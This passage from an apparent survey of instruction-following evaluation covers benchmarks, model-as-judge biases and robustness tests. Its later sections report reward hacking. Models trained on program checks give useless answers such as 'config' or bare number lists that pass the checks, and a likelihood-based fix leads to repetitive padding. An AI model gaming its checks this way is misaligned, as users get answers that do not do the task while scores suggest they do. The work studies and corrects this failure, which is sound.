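On those 321 prompts, GPT-5 scored 95.0% in English and averaged 88.9% across the other 14 languages, using loose prompt-level scoring. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 91.6% to 72.0%. The models are probably weaker in these languages, but awkward translations may explain part of the gap. Jayakumar and colleagues cite Marco-Bench-MIF, a 30-language benchmark that found machine-translated prompts underestimate accuracy by 7–22% compared with localised ones. Translation also makes some constraints unnatural, such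 as requiring a first word that the language's word order would put elsewhere.

To avoid this, the researchers made a second set of prompts from original texts in each language. They searched for passages that already met a constraint, such as using a common keyword exactly twice, and had Gemini 2.5 write a prompt that could have produced each passage. These prompts differ from language to language, so readers cannot use the scores to tell whether a model is better at Hindi or Tamil.

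Chinese needs different counting rules because it does not put spaces between words. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about images, counts Chinese characters instead of words and treats a run of digits as one unit. It also labels each constraint as suitable for Chinese, English or both, so that no prompt asks for capital letters in Chinese. It keeps a prompt only if a model's answer passes all the checks, which shows that the constraints can be met together. However, this also discards prompts that are possible but too hard for that model, and those would help tell the best models apart.

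## Using a language model as the judge

A program can count the words in an explanation of inflation, but it can't decide whether a ten-year-old would understand them. A model judge can attempt both. A short program then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, and it needs a rule for replies it can't read. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), an unreadable first reply counted as a vote for answer A. The researchers couldn't tell how often this happened because their software had not saved the raw replies.

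### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A model judge can score one answer on a fixed scale, choose the better of two answers, or mark each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. With 14 models, pairwise comparison takes 182 verdicts per prompt if the judge compares all 91 pairs in both orders, while direct scoring takes 14.

Rubrics take more work to write. For Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, experts wrote or checked 2,250 yes-or-no questions for 500 prompts. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative. Each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The rubric has eight criteria:

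| Criterion | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The text contains hotel reviews | No |
| There are exactly ten, from ten customers | Yes |
| Each review is one sentence long | Yes, apart from unusual punctuation |
| Five are positive and five negative | No |
| Each begins with "CUSTOMER" and the number | Yes |
| A summary follows the reviews | Only that some text follows |
| The summary has two sentences | Yes, if the program can find it |
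| The summary captures the overall sentiment and key points | No |

A single two-sentence review fails the third criterion, even if the other nine are correct.

Qin and colleagues score a model by the share of all criteria that its answers meet. Suppose a model's answers meet six of the eight criteria for one prompt and all three for an easier prompt. The score is (6 + 3) / (8 + 3), or 81.8%. Averaging the two prompts equally would give 87.5%, and counting only prompts with every criterion met would give 50%. An evaluator therefore has to report the scoring rule along with the judge.

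### Biases and their corrections

In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 14.7%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five other judges, but its test used two identical answers and measured only whether a judge chose one position more often overall. A judge that favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others could pass that test and still change many verdicts when the order was reversed. Evaluators usually correct for position bias by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the cost.

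Soumik also tested judges on pairs with equivalent content, where the correct verdict was a tie. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, one answer used Markdown and the other was plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for Markdown |
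|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Some of the preference for Markdown may also arise because it makes answers easier to read. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. An evaluator can remove the formatting before judging, unless the prompt asked for a particular format.

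The most effective correction in Soumik's main comparison gave the judge a rubric, had it reason step by step and had it compare the answers in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Gemini cost about a fifteenth as much per comparison. The 1.5-point difference between them is well within the margin of error for 400 pairs, so the result supports choosing Gemini because it is cheaper but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

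A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with IFEval, whose program checks supply the correct verdicts. They calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

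A judge that wrongly passes 13% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.3. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its margin of error was so wide that it may have had no self-preference.

The bias was larger in pairwise comparisons, where the judge's own answer appears next to another model's. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

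The same experiment gives a strong reason to use program checks where possible. The judges' verdicts on IFEval's constraints matched the program checks only 81% to 91% of the time. Flaws in the checks may explain some of the mismatches, but probably not most.

### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 on the same questions

INFOBENCH was an early test of whether a model could replace human raters on a rubric. GPT-4, three experts and crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged five models' answers to 50 of the prompts, for a total of 250 answers. Three crowd workers judged each answer, and their majority verdict counted. GPT-4 received the rubric's questions one at a time, along with its replies to the earlier ones.

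| Judge | Cost | Time | Correct yes-or-no verdicts | Correct comparisons of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd and cost about a tenth as much. The experts have perfect scores only because their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

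The last column compares how many criteria two models' answers met. GPT-4 got 89% of the individual verdicts right but only 59% of these comparisons, because one wrong verdict can turn a tie into a win. It reversed the winner and loser in only 3.0% of comparisons, while the crowd did so in 13.7%.

Qin and colleagues also found that rubrics made the experts more consistent with each other. When they compared pairs of answers using the three experts' overall scores from 1 to 5, agreement had a kappa of 0.284. With rubrics, it was 0.532. The experts always gave the overall scores first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the answers again.

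Qin and colleagues then used GPT-4 to grade six models on all 500 prompts. The top five scored between 84.4% and 89.4%, but GPT-4 had made errors on 11% of the test questions. Random errors would largely cancel out over 2,250 criteria, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not, and the highest-scoring model was a newer version of GPT-4.

### How accurate model judges are

Later studies tested many more judges. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 open-weight models with 15 judging procedures and compared the verdicts with human choices between two answers. It also tested proprietary models with a simple prompt to pick the better answer. The table shows two of these models. Random guessing would score 50%.

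| Dataset | Pairs | Human agreement | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 90% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 95% | 84.5% | 36.4% |
| MTBench | 200 | 81% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| InstruSum | 411 | 100% | 81.3% | 63.5% |

In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer has some superficial appeal, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it almost two-thirds of the time. Human agreement on InstruSum is perfect because the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters were unanimous.

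Using a better model helped more than using an elaborate procedure. Across the 25 open-weight models, the simple prompt was right 66.2% of the time and the best procedure 67.9%. A simulated debate between several judges scored about 62%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, to 65.6%, although it had improved some of Soumik's judges. This may be because the simple prompt in ReIFE already included rules against common biases, which left less to correct, whereas Soumik's starting prompt was minimal.

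Liu and colleagues asked each judge to resolve any conflict between its verdicts on the two orders. This raised agreement between the orders from 0.46 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Another way to help a judge is to show it a good answer. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human-written answers to 438 prompts from 11 categories, such as summarising and brainstorming. Four raters compared each of 1,752 pairs of model answers without seeing the human-written answer. The researchers then measured how often a judge agreed with the majority of three raters, averaged over every possible set of three.

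The human-written answer raised GPT-4's agreement from 59.4% to 62.6%, the largest overall gain at 3.2 points. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 67.9%, while a much smaller Llama model got worse. Reference answers helped most when the question had a definite answer. On questions about a supplied text, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 64.8% to 73.0%, but on brainstorming it fell from 65.3% to 62.5%. A reference answer shows only one of many good lists of ideas, and the judge may penalise the others for differing from it.

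Lyu and colleagues chose the best method for each category and reached 69.4% agreement with the majority of human raters, compared with 67.0% for a single rater. This doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than people, because a rater's unusual tastes lower that person's agreement with the majority, while a judge can do well by predicting the common opinion. The researchers also chose the methods and measured agreement on the same data, so the 69.4% is probably a little too high.

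*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It covers 842 instructions, including conversations and system prompts, and has judges check each constraint and rank several answers from the same model. It scores the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 22 judges, scored 0.609, while people scored 0.755. If ties are ignored, Gemini put about 80% of pairs in the right order and people put about 88%.

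The judges were much better at recognising satisfied constraints than violations. About 75% of the constraints in the data were satisfied, so a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would score roughly 0.85 on the benchmark's measure of recognising satisfied constraints and zero on the matching measure for violations. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.840 and 0.251, so it did no better than this baseline on the first measure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 and 0.681. Reporting only overall agreement could hide this weakness, particularly when the models being tested rarely fail.

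Language model judges did better when they used a checklist of constraints than when they compared whole answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 with the checklist and 0.513 without it. Constraints on style and situation were harder to judge than those on numbers and format. Answers from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they differed less, so a judge that worked well last year may be less reliable on this year's models.

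Asking the same judge repeatedly has limited value. In IF-RewardBench, using five votes instead of one raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes did not raise it further. In the study by Yang and colleagues, five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlation between errors for the Qwen3 judges was at least 0.944. Under the correction used for several raters on one pair, five such votes are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.944), or about 1.05, independent votes.

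### One set of answers, three judges

*ComplexIF*, from November 2026, uses programs to check answers to one set of tasks and a language model to judge answers to another. It tests 14 models and scores only the final answer in each multi-turn conversation.

To build the program-checked tasks, the researchers removed the constraints from requests in existing benchmarks. A language model expanded each request into a conversation of four to ten user turns and worked one to three new constraints into it. A program discarded the task if the rewriting had changed any number or quoted phrase. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote up to eight final answers, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one answer met every constraint. This left 2,243 tasks. The researchers removed 26 that were too long and 71 with unsuitable constraints, then reduced the most common types, leaving 1,245.

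For the rubric tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new prompts and criteria modelled on human-written ones from another benchmark, AdvancedIF. These tasks had to pass the same eight-attempt filter. The researchers also removed criteria about earlier turns, because nobody could judge them from the final answer. The remaining 1,471 tasks have 10,003 criteria. Programs check 2,044 of these, and a model judge checks the other 7,959.

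The filter removes impossible tasks, but it may also favour the model that supplied the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the rubric tasks, all of which it had already solved at least once.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the program-checked tasks, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of them. The average for all 14 models was 25.1%. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, while the share of individual constraints met stayed roughly level. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

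The ranking partly reflects the settings, because the proprietary models could reason before answering while most of the open-weight models ran with reasoning turned off. In a separate test, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

On the rubric tasks, models met 90.6% of individual criteria, but the share of tasks on which they met every criterion ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. These figures are averages over three judges, which graded the same stored answers. The table gives each judge's results for some of the models.

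| Model tested | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points, but the correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97. The judges differed in a fairly consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the highest score to 12 models, and GPT-5.5 gave the lowest to 13.

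Even a low rate of disagreement on individual criteria can affect many tasks. The two judges that agreed most closely differed on 5.5% of the criteria they judged. A task has 5.4 such criteria on average, so if the disagreements were independent, about 26% of tasks would contain at least one. Corrected for chance, agreement on individual criteria was only moderate, with kappas from 0.53 to 0.64.

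Whether an absolute claim such as "this model meets every criterion in at least 70% of tasks" is true depends on the judge. Five models pass that threshold when Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge, and two pass with either of the other judges. Comparing scores from different judges can also reverse the order of two models, even when the gap between them is large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 74.1% with one judge and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 73.3% with another, but every judge scores Opus 4.6 higher than Sonnet 4.5, by 5.8 to 7.9 points.

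A claim that one model is better than another is safer if the same judge graded both and the gap is large. The 14 models differed widely, which makes a high correlation between rankings more likely. The judges disagreed about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were closer. Claude Opus 4.6 put Sonnet ahead by 0.8 points, while GPT-5.5 put Gemini ahead by 3.6 points.

GPT-OSS 120B showed no clear sign of self-preference when tested, since it was just as generous to other weak models. The published scores give more reason to suspect that Claude Opus 4.6 favors its own family. It gave the three Claude models an average of 7.6 points more than the other two judges did, but gave the two Gemini models, which are about as strong, only 4.9 points more. However, Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the criteria, and related models may be more likely to interpret them as it does, which could also explain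 the gap.

### Fixed weights and hosted judges

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight judge can keep using the same model for years, whereas a hosted judge may change or disappear. Lyu and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-70B for HREF partly for this reason, and because running it locally kept their test prompts private. Other teams using an open-weight judge can also copy its temperature and software settings.

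The name of a hosted model may not identify a fixed version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some providers can point the same name to a new model. The researchers had 12 hosted judges rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of their study and found no evidence of unannounced changes. This result is reassuring for short studies, but a benchmark may stay in use for years.

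Replacing a judge with a newer version of the same model can change the results drastically. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models as reviewers of scientific papers, newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini had acceptance rates 52 and 53 percentage points lower than earlier versions. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

However, newer judges are not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight models as judges of research proposals, and the newer Qwen judge was more lenient. A minor update to Mistral Small caused it to give 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments about each one. The update did not have this effect on code reviews, so its effect on judging instruction following could differ from both.

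Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. If all the scores differ from the old judge's by a similar amount, the evaluator can adjust for the difference. If the order has changed, the old answers need rescoring. The evaluator should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. Keeping the old judge avoids these problems but preserves its errors, and the old judge may be too weak to tell newer models apart. An evaluator who has stored the answers can run both judges on them and publish both sets of scores.

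### Validating a judge against human labels

Researchers validate a judge against human labels, which new raters may not reproduce. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect judge would then appear 90% accurate. A judge that was right 92% of the time, with errors unrelated to the raters', would match 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10, or 83.6%, of the labels. A judge that made exactly the same errors as the raters, perhaps because both favoured longer answers, would appear perfect but be right 90% of the time.

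More careful labelling reduces the problem but can make the test easier. For IF-RewardBench, agreement between pairs of annotators on whether answers met the constraints initially had a kappa of 0.67. A second round of checking raised this to 0.87, and Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2% of preferences that both checkers considered correct. The remaining labels are more reliable, but an evaluator will also have to judge ambiguous cases like those they removed.

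Pombal and colleagues needed no human labels because they used IFEval, where code supplies the correct verdicts. Code cannot check a constraint such as "for a ten-year-old". For such constraints, the evaluator can recruit two separate groups of raters and compare the judge with each. If the judge agrees much better with one group than with the other, as GPT-4 did with the two crowds in *HELM Instruct*, a single accuracy figure would be misleading.

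## What a high score on program checks can hide

GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts. That score doesn't show whether it can handle kinds of constraint it wasn't trained on, whether it would still pass after a small change to the prompt, or whether its answers are useful. Researchers have built a test for each of these.

### Unfamiliar constraints

A developer who wants a higher IFEval score can generate thousands of practice prompts from the benchmark's 25 constraint types, as Nvidia did for its Nemotron-4 340B model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which uses 58 new types of verifiable constraint to test how well models do without such practice. The benchmark attaches these constraints to 300 unpublished prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One constraint requires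 every Nth word to be French, and another requires two statements for every question. People checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt.

Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while some much smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit, learning IFEval's constraint types instead of a general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even without practice at either. The number of constraints can't explain the gap, because IFBench has fewer per prompt. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts one constraint in 256 of its prompts and two in the other 44, or about 1.15 per prompt,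 compared with 1.5 in IFEval.

The training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, program checks give each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. A version of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so the training carried over to unfamiliar constraints to some extent.

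When the researchers varied how many of IFEval's constraint types they included in training, IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed much less. They also trained a model on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the tested range. An IFEval score therefore depends partly on whether the model was trained on IFEval's constraint types and the values it uses in them.

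### IFBench in public rankings

In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created IFBench, published a case for using it, largely in the words of Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis. Jackson argued that developers care about instruction following and that IFBench's casual, varied prompts resemble real use. Most benchmarks in the index saturate within about six months, but IFBench had not. Jackson attributed this to AI companies concentrating on training for coding and tool use, which rarely also improves instruction following.

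IFBench also ranked models differently from the overall index. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the index. This difference may mean that IFBench measures something the other benchmarks don't.

Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. That reason is hard to reconcile with the gap of more than 24 points between Grok and Claude, but the top scores have barely moved since. In late November, the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The company still runs the benchmark on new models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 prompts five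 times, and the company reports the loose prompt-level score. The choice of prompts alone gives a score of 83% a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the three leaders are effectively tied.

Parts of the case for IFBench are overstated. Ai2 describes it as forcing a model to obey several rules in one response, but 85% of the prompts have a single constraint. Only the requests come from real users, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived".

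### Small changes to the prompt

A model may also pass a prompt and then fail a slightly different one. To measure this, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It groups each of IFEval's 541 prompts with nine variants, three of each kind below. One language model wrote the variants, and another checked that they matched the scoring code.

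| Kind of variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words |
| New wording | Write a blog-style article on the same topic, at least 400 words long |
| Extra constraint, which the program does not score | Also use plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint or task | Write around 450 words instead of at least 400 |

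The score, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which the model passes all ten prompts. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, including these:

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

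The paper's headline drop of up to 61.8% is relative and comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. GPT-5 had the smallest drop. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-3-27B placing 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

Each score drops partly because passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt independently, it would pass all ten in 65.8% of groups. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups.

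Running the original prompt ten times gives a fairer comparison. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten runs on 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the variants. Changing the prompt therefore seems to account for about 15 points of its 21-point drop. This estimate is rough because the repeated runs used random sampling and the variants did not.

Rewording caused the fewest failures. Each group contained an original prompt and three variants of one kind. Llama passed all four prompts in 88.9% of groups when the variants were reworded, 80.0% when they added a constraint, and 80.6% when they changed a constraint or the task. Some of those changes make the prompt harder, since "around 450 words" leaves less room than "at least 400". But added difficulty can't explain every failure. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures, although the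 new limit is looser.

One remedy is to generate several answers and keep one that passes the checks. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama did with one. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses how well an answer does the task, so this method could select a useless answer that passes the checks.

### Passing the check without answering the request

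Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found such answers from frontier models. They gave models IFBench requests with and without their constraints. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then scored from 1 to 10 how well each answer served the request.

For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that scored an average of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That reply passed the program check but scored 2.00 for quality.

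Across the frontier models, higher constraint satisfaction tended to go with lower response quality. All the models that Yoon and colleagues tested with and without a constraint answered well without one, so the pattern was not due to some models being weaker in general. Those with the highest constraint satisfaction lost the most quality when a constraint was added. This suggests another explanation for the low IFBench scores of the Claude models, which may prioritize the request when it competes with the constraint. To test this, an evaluator would need each model's scores for both constraint satisfaction and response quality.

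Training on program checks may be one reason a model can score high on them and still give poor answers. In three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family, the version trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the version before it but gave worse answers. That training also included other tasks, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of training on the checks.

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen a similar loss in their own experiment. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example they published, the prompt gave a maths problem about the price of flowers and asked for at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords in bold. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what the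 reward was meant to encourage.

In a controlled experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B on prompts with one to five verifiable constraints. On IFBench, training on the checks raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% but cut response quality from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in all five cases.

In one prompt, the model had to explain some code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a clear explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

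### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what goes wrong. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y an answer. The probability that a good model would give answer y to the full prompt is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first term on the right, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which is 1 or 0 for a verifiable constraint. The second, p(y | x), is the probability that the model gives this answer when given the request without the constraint. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

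Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of inflation that contains exactly five numbers. An explanation with six numbers has a first term of 0, which rules it out. An explanation with five numbers and the bare list "0 1 2 3 4" both have a first term of 1. The second term is what separates them, because a model asked only to explain inflation would almost never reply with a list of numbers. A reward based on the program check uses only the first term, so the explanation and the list get the same reward.

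To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues gave a copy of the model from before training the request alone and calculated the average log-likelihood of the new answer:

ℓ(y) = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of log p(each token | request and earlier tokens)

For the smallest model without reasoning, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 after training on the checks, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. The new answers were very unlike what the original model would have written in response to the request.

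Adding this likelihood to the reward as a correction created a new form of reward hacking. The model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after training on the checks alone.

### A corrected reward

Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF, rewards an answer for falling within a range of likelihoods instead of for being as likely as possible. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is given the request alone. The likelihood of the answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and that of the answer written without them sets the upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, a new answer with likelihood ℓ receives one of these rewards:

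| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | Share of constraints met |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets at least one |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

An answer below the range gets no bonus because it may fail to address the request, and an answer above the range gets no reward because it may be repetitive. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no answer gets a bonus, and only answers above ℓ₁ lose their reward.

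| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program checks alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It still preserved more of the gain than a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the original 22.22%. CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality.

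The method assumes that the original model answers requests well, since its answers set the range. Yoon and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, whose average quality was already mediocre. It may work better or worse on frontier models.

Other researchers add a direct judgement of quality to the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, trained to predict human preferences. An answer that met constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it highly and lost half a point if not. This brought Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 after training on the checks alone. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a rival benchmark, objects that such a score measures general quality without separating the request from the constraints. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) addresses this by having a language model identify what the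 user wanted and decide whether the answer provides it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes that test and all the others.

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a reward from a stronger model judge. Models trained with the judge's reward scored higher on quality, both for Tülu (5.43 against 5.23) and for Qwen3-4B with reasoning (5.32 against 4.95), but slightly lower on constraint satisfaction. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF has the practical benefit of needing no judge during training.

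### Would people see the same loss of quality?

Yoon and colleagues used no human raters, so their quality scores could reflect the judges' biases. For the frontier models, they used judges from three companies, which makes it less likely that one judge's preference for its own model family explains the result, but the judges could all prefer longer answers. The judges' instructions listed depth as a criterion, and training on the checks shortened the smallest model's answers from an average of 485 tokens to 152.

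The judges also scored each answer against the request alone. If the prompt required every third word to be French, the answer would look strange to a judge that did not know this. Some of the measured loss may therefore be a penalty for obeying the constraint. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a related problem in test items built with IFBench constraints. Strong models sometimes voted for a fluent answer over one that met the constraint better. In other cases the models were right and the label was wrong. One prompt required the word "aside" in the 15th sentence, but the answer labelled correct had it in its fifth note.

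Benchmarks with more specific criteria support the finding. Yoon and colleagues tested the trained models on three that use rubrics or similar questions, some written by experts. Training on the checks improved only 14 of 45 results, while CALIF improved 40. On questions about whether an answer was useful and factual, Tülu's score fell from 58.89% to 49.99% after training on the checks, but only to 58.60% with CALIF. Narrow questions reduce the influence of a judge's preferences, but the judges were still language models.

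The closest human test is in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), which added simple constraints to 40 ordinary requests. It reports that helpfulness collapsed even though more than 90% of answers met most of the constraints. The study used model judges and ten people with scientific or technical training, who rated pairs of answers without knowing which came from the constrained prompt. However, it tested the effect of adding a constraint rather than of training on program checks, and most of its models were small.

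*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how people could score both constraint adherence and helpfulness. Three professional linguists rated 200 answers on each, and on overall quality, using a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt averaged 3.21 for adherence and 4.15 for helpfulness. Its overall score of 3.68, exactly halfway between the two, would have hidden the difference if reported alone.

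A similar test of Yoon and colleagues' finding would be cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's answers to those of a model trained only on the checks in 78% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Even if people preferred them only 60% of the time, 194 independent comparisons would give 80% power and cost about $250 at FLASK's rate. The raters should see the whole prompt so they know why an answer is oddly written.

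Anyone can see without a human study that "config" doesn't explain a piece of code, but human ratings could establish how common such answers are and how much of the average loss users would notice.

### When lower quality is a fair price

Some constraints make a good answer harder to write. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. Even a skilled writer would have to leave out useful details, and a user who insists on the rule should expect that. If an online form accepts only 100 characters, a shorter and less informative answer is better than one the form rejects.

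But much of the loss in Yoon and colleagues' experiment was avoidable. On prompts where a model met the constraints both before and after training on the checks, quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. The model could already satisfy those constraints with a better answer. With CALIF, quality on such prompts was unchanged.

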